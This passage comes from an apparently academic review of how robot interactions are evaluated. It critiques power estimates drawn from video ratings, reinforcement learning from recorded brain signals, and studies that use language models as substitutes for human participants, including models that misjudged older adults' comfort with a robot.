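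They also used the video ratings to calculate that 22 people would give the real experiment a 95 per cent chance of detecting the difference in social intelligence. This was optimistic, because each online participant had rated all four versions, which removes differences between people from the calculation, whereas each person at the real door met only one. With the difference and spread they found at the door, a study with 26 people would get a significant result only about half the time, though theirs narrowly did (p = .047).

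For the real test, Hauser and colleagues chose the two versions that differed most. They expect video to be less informative when people interact with a robot at length. Feeding is such an interaction. A viewer can see that the spoon has stopped at the mouth but doesn't have to decide whether to lean forward.

### Replacing the participant altogether

Some researchers have tried to do without participants by reusing recorded reactions or asking a language model. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) trained a simulated arm with brain signals recorded from 12 people who had watched a different robot make mistakes. A classifier estimated from each signal the probability that the person had noticed an error, and a lower probability meant a higher reward. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 per cent of attempts,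 compared with 54 per cent when trained with a detailed hand-written reward and none when trained with one based only on success and collisions.

The 12 people never saw the simulated arm, so their recorded signals can't be reactions to its movements. A program decided when to replay a signal associated with an error. Kim and colleagues then scored the movements against a path they had defined in advance. The experiment shows that a robot can learn from such a noisy signal, but not that the people who supplied it would like the result.

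Language models can at least rate the specific interaction being evaluated. In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) gave five models the transcripts of conversations between a robot and 25 older adults, and asked the models to rate, from the robot's point of view, how each person had experienced the conversation. The models' ratings of enjoyment correlated with the people's own at 0.46 to 0.72, depending on the model. For comfort, the correlations were between −0.44 and −0.67, meaning that the models tended to give higher comfort ratings to people who had found the conversation stranger.

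Lockwood and colleagues explain that the models mistake engagement for comfort. A person can be fascinated by a robot and talk a lot because she finds it strange. The models also rated the same conversation very consistently, so a researcher could not have discovered the problem by repeating the ratings.

The negative correlations for comfort may instead come from a scoring mistake. The comfort scores come from a question about strangeness with the scale reversed, and a mistake in the reversal would turn positive correlations into negative ones of the same size. The averages can't rule this out, because the people's average was exactly 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, which stays the same when the scale is reversed. In a further test with artificial conversations, the models' scores for this item fell as the conversations became friendlier, as they should if the item measures strangeness rather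 than comfort.

The result of a small follow-up with a physical robot doesn't depend on this reversal. Four members of the laboratory talked to the robot and rated the strangeness of the conversation at 3.5 on average, while the language model that controlled it gave a rating of 1.25. The model greatly underestimated how strange people found the conversation, although ratings from four colleagues can't show whether it also gets the order wrong. Errors about comfort matter more than errors about enjoyment for a robot that works close to people.

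Studies outside robotics have found related problems. Hoq and Weninger (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, gave people and language models the same survey experiment about how accurate they considered certain information. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not consistently reproduce their size. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, come closer to reward learning. They tested algorithms that infer a person's writing style preferences over repeated interactions, once with 30 people and once with the language model GPT-4o as the participant. GPT-4o's texts and judgements showed signs of bias and lacked depth, and it did not simulate the people accurately.

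Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that language models' answers can diverge from people's when a small change in wording greatly alters the meaning of a question, even for a model trained specifically on psychological data. They recommend checking language models against human responses for every new application. A researcher who follows this advice with a new care robot will need human participants to find out whether a language model could have replaced them.
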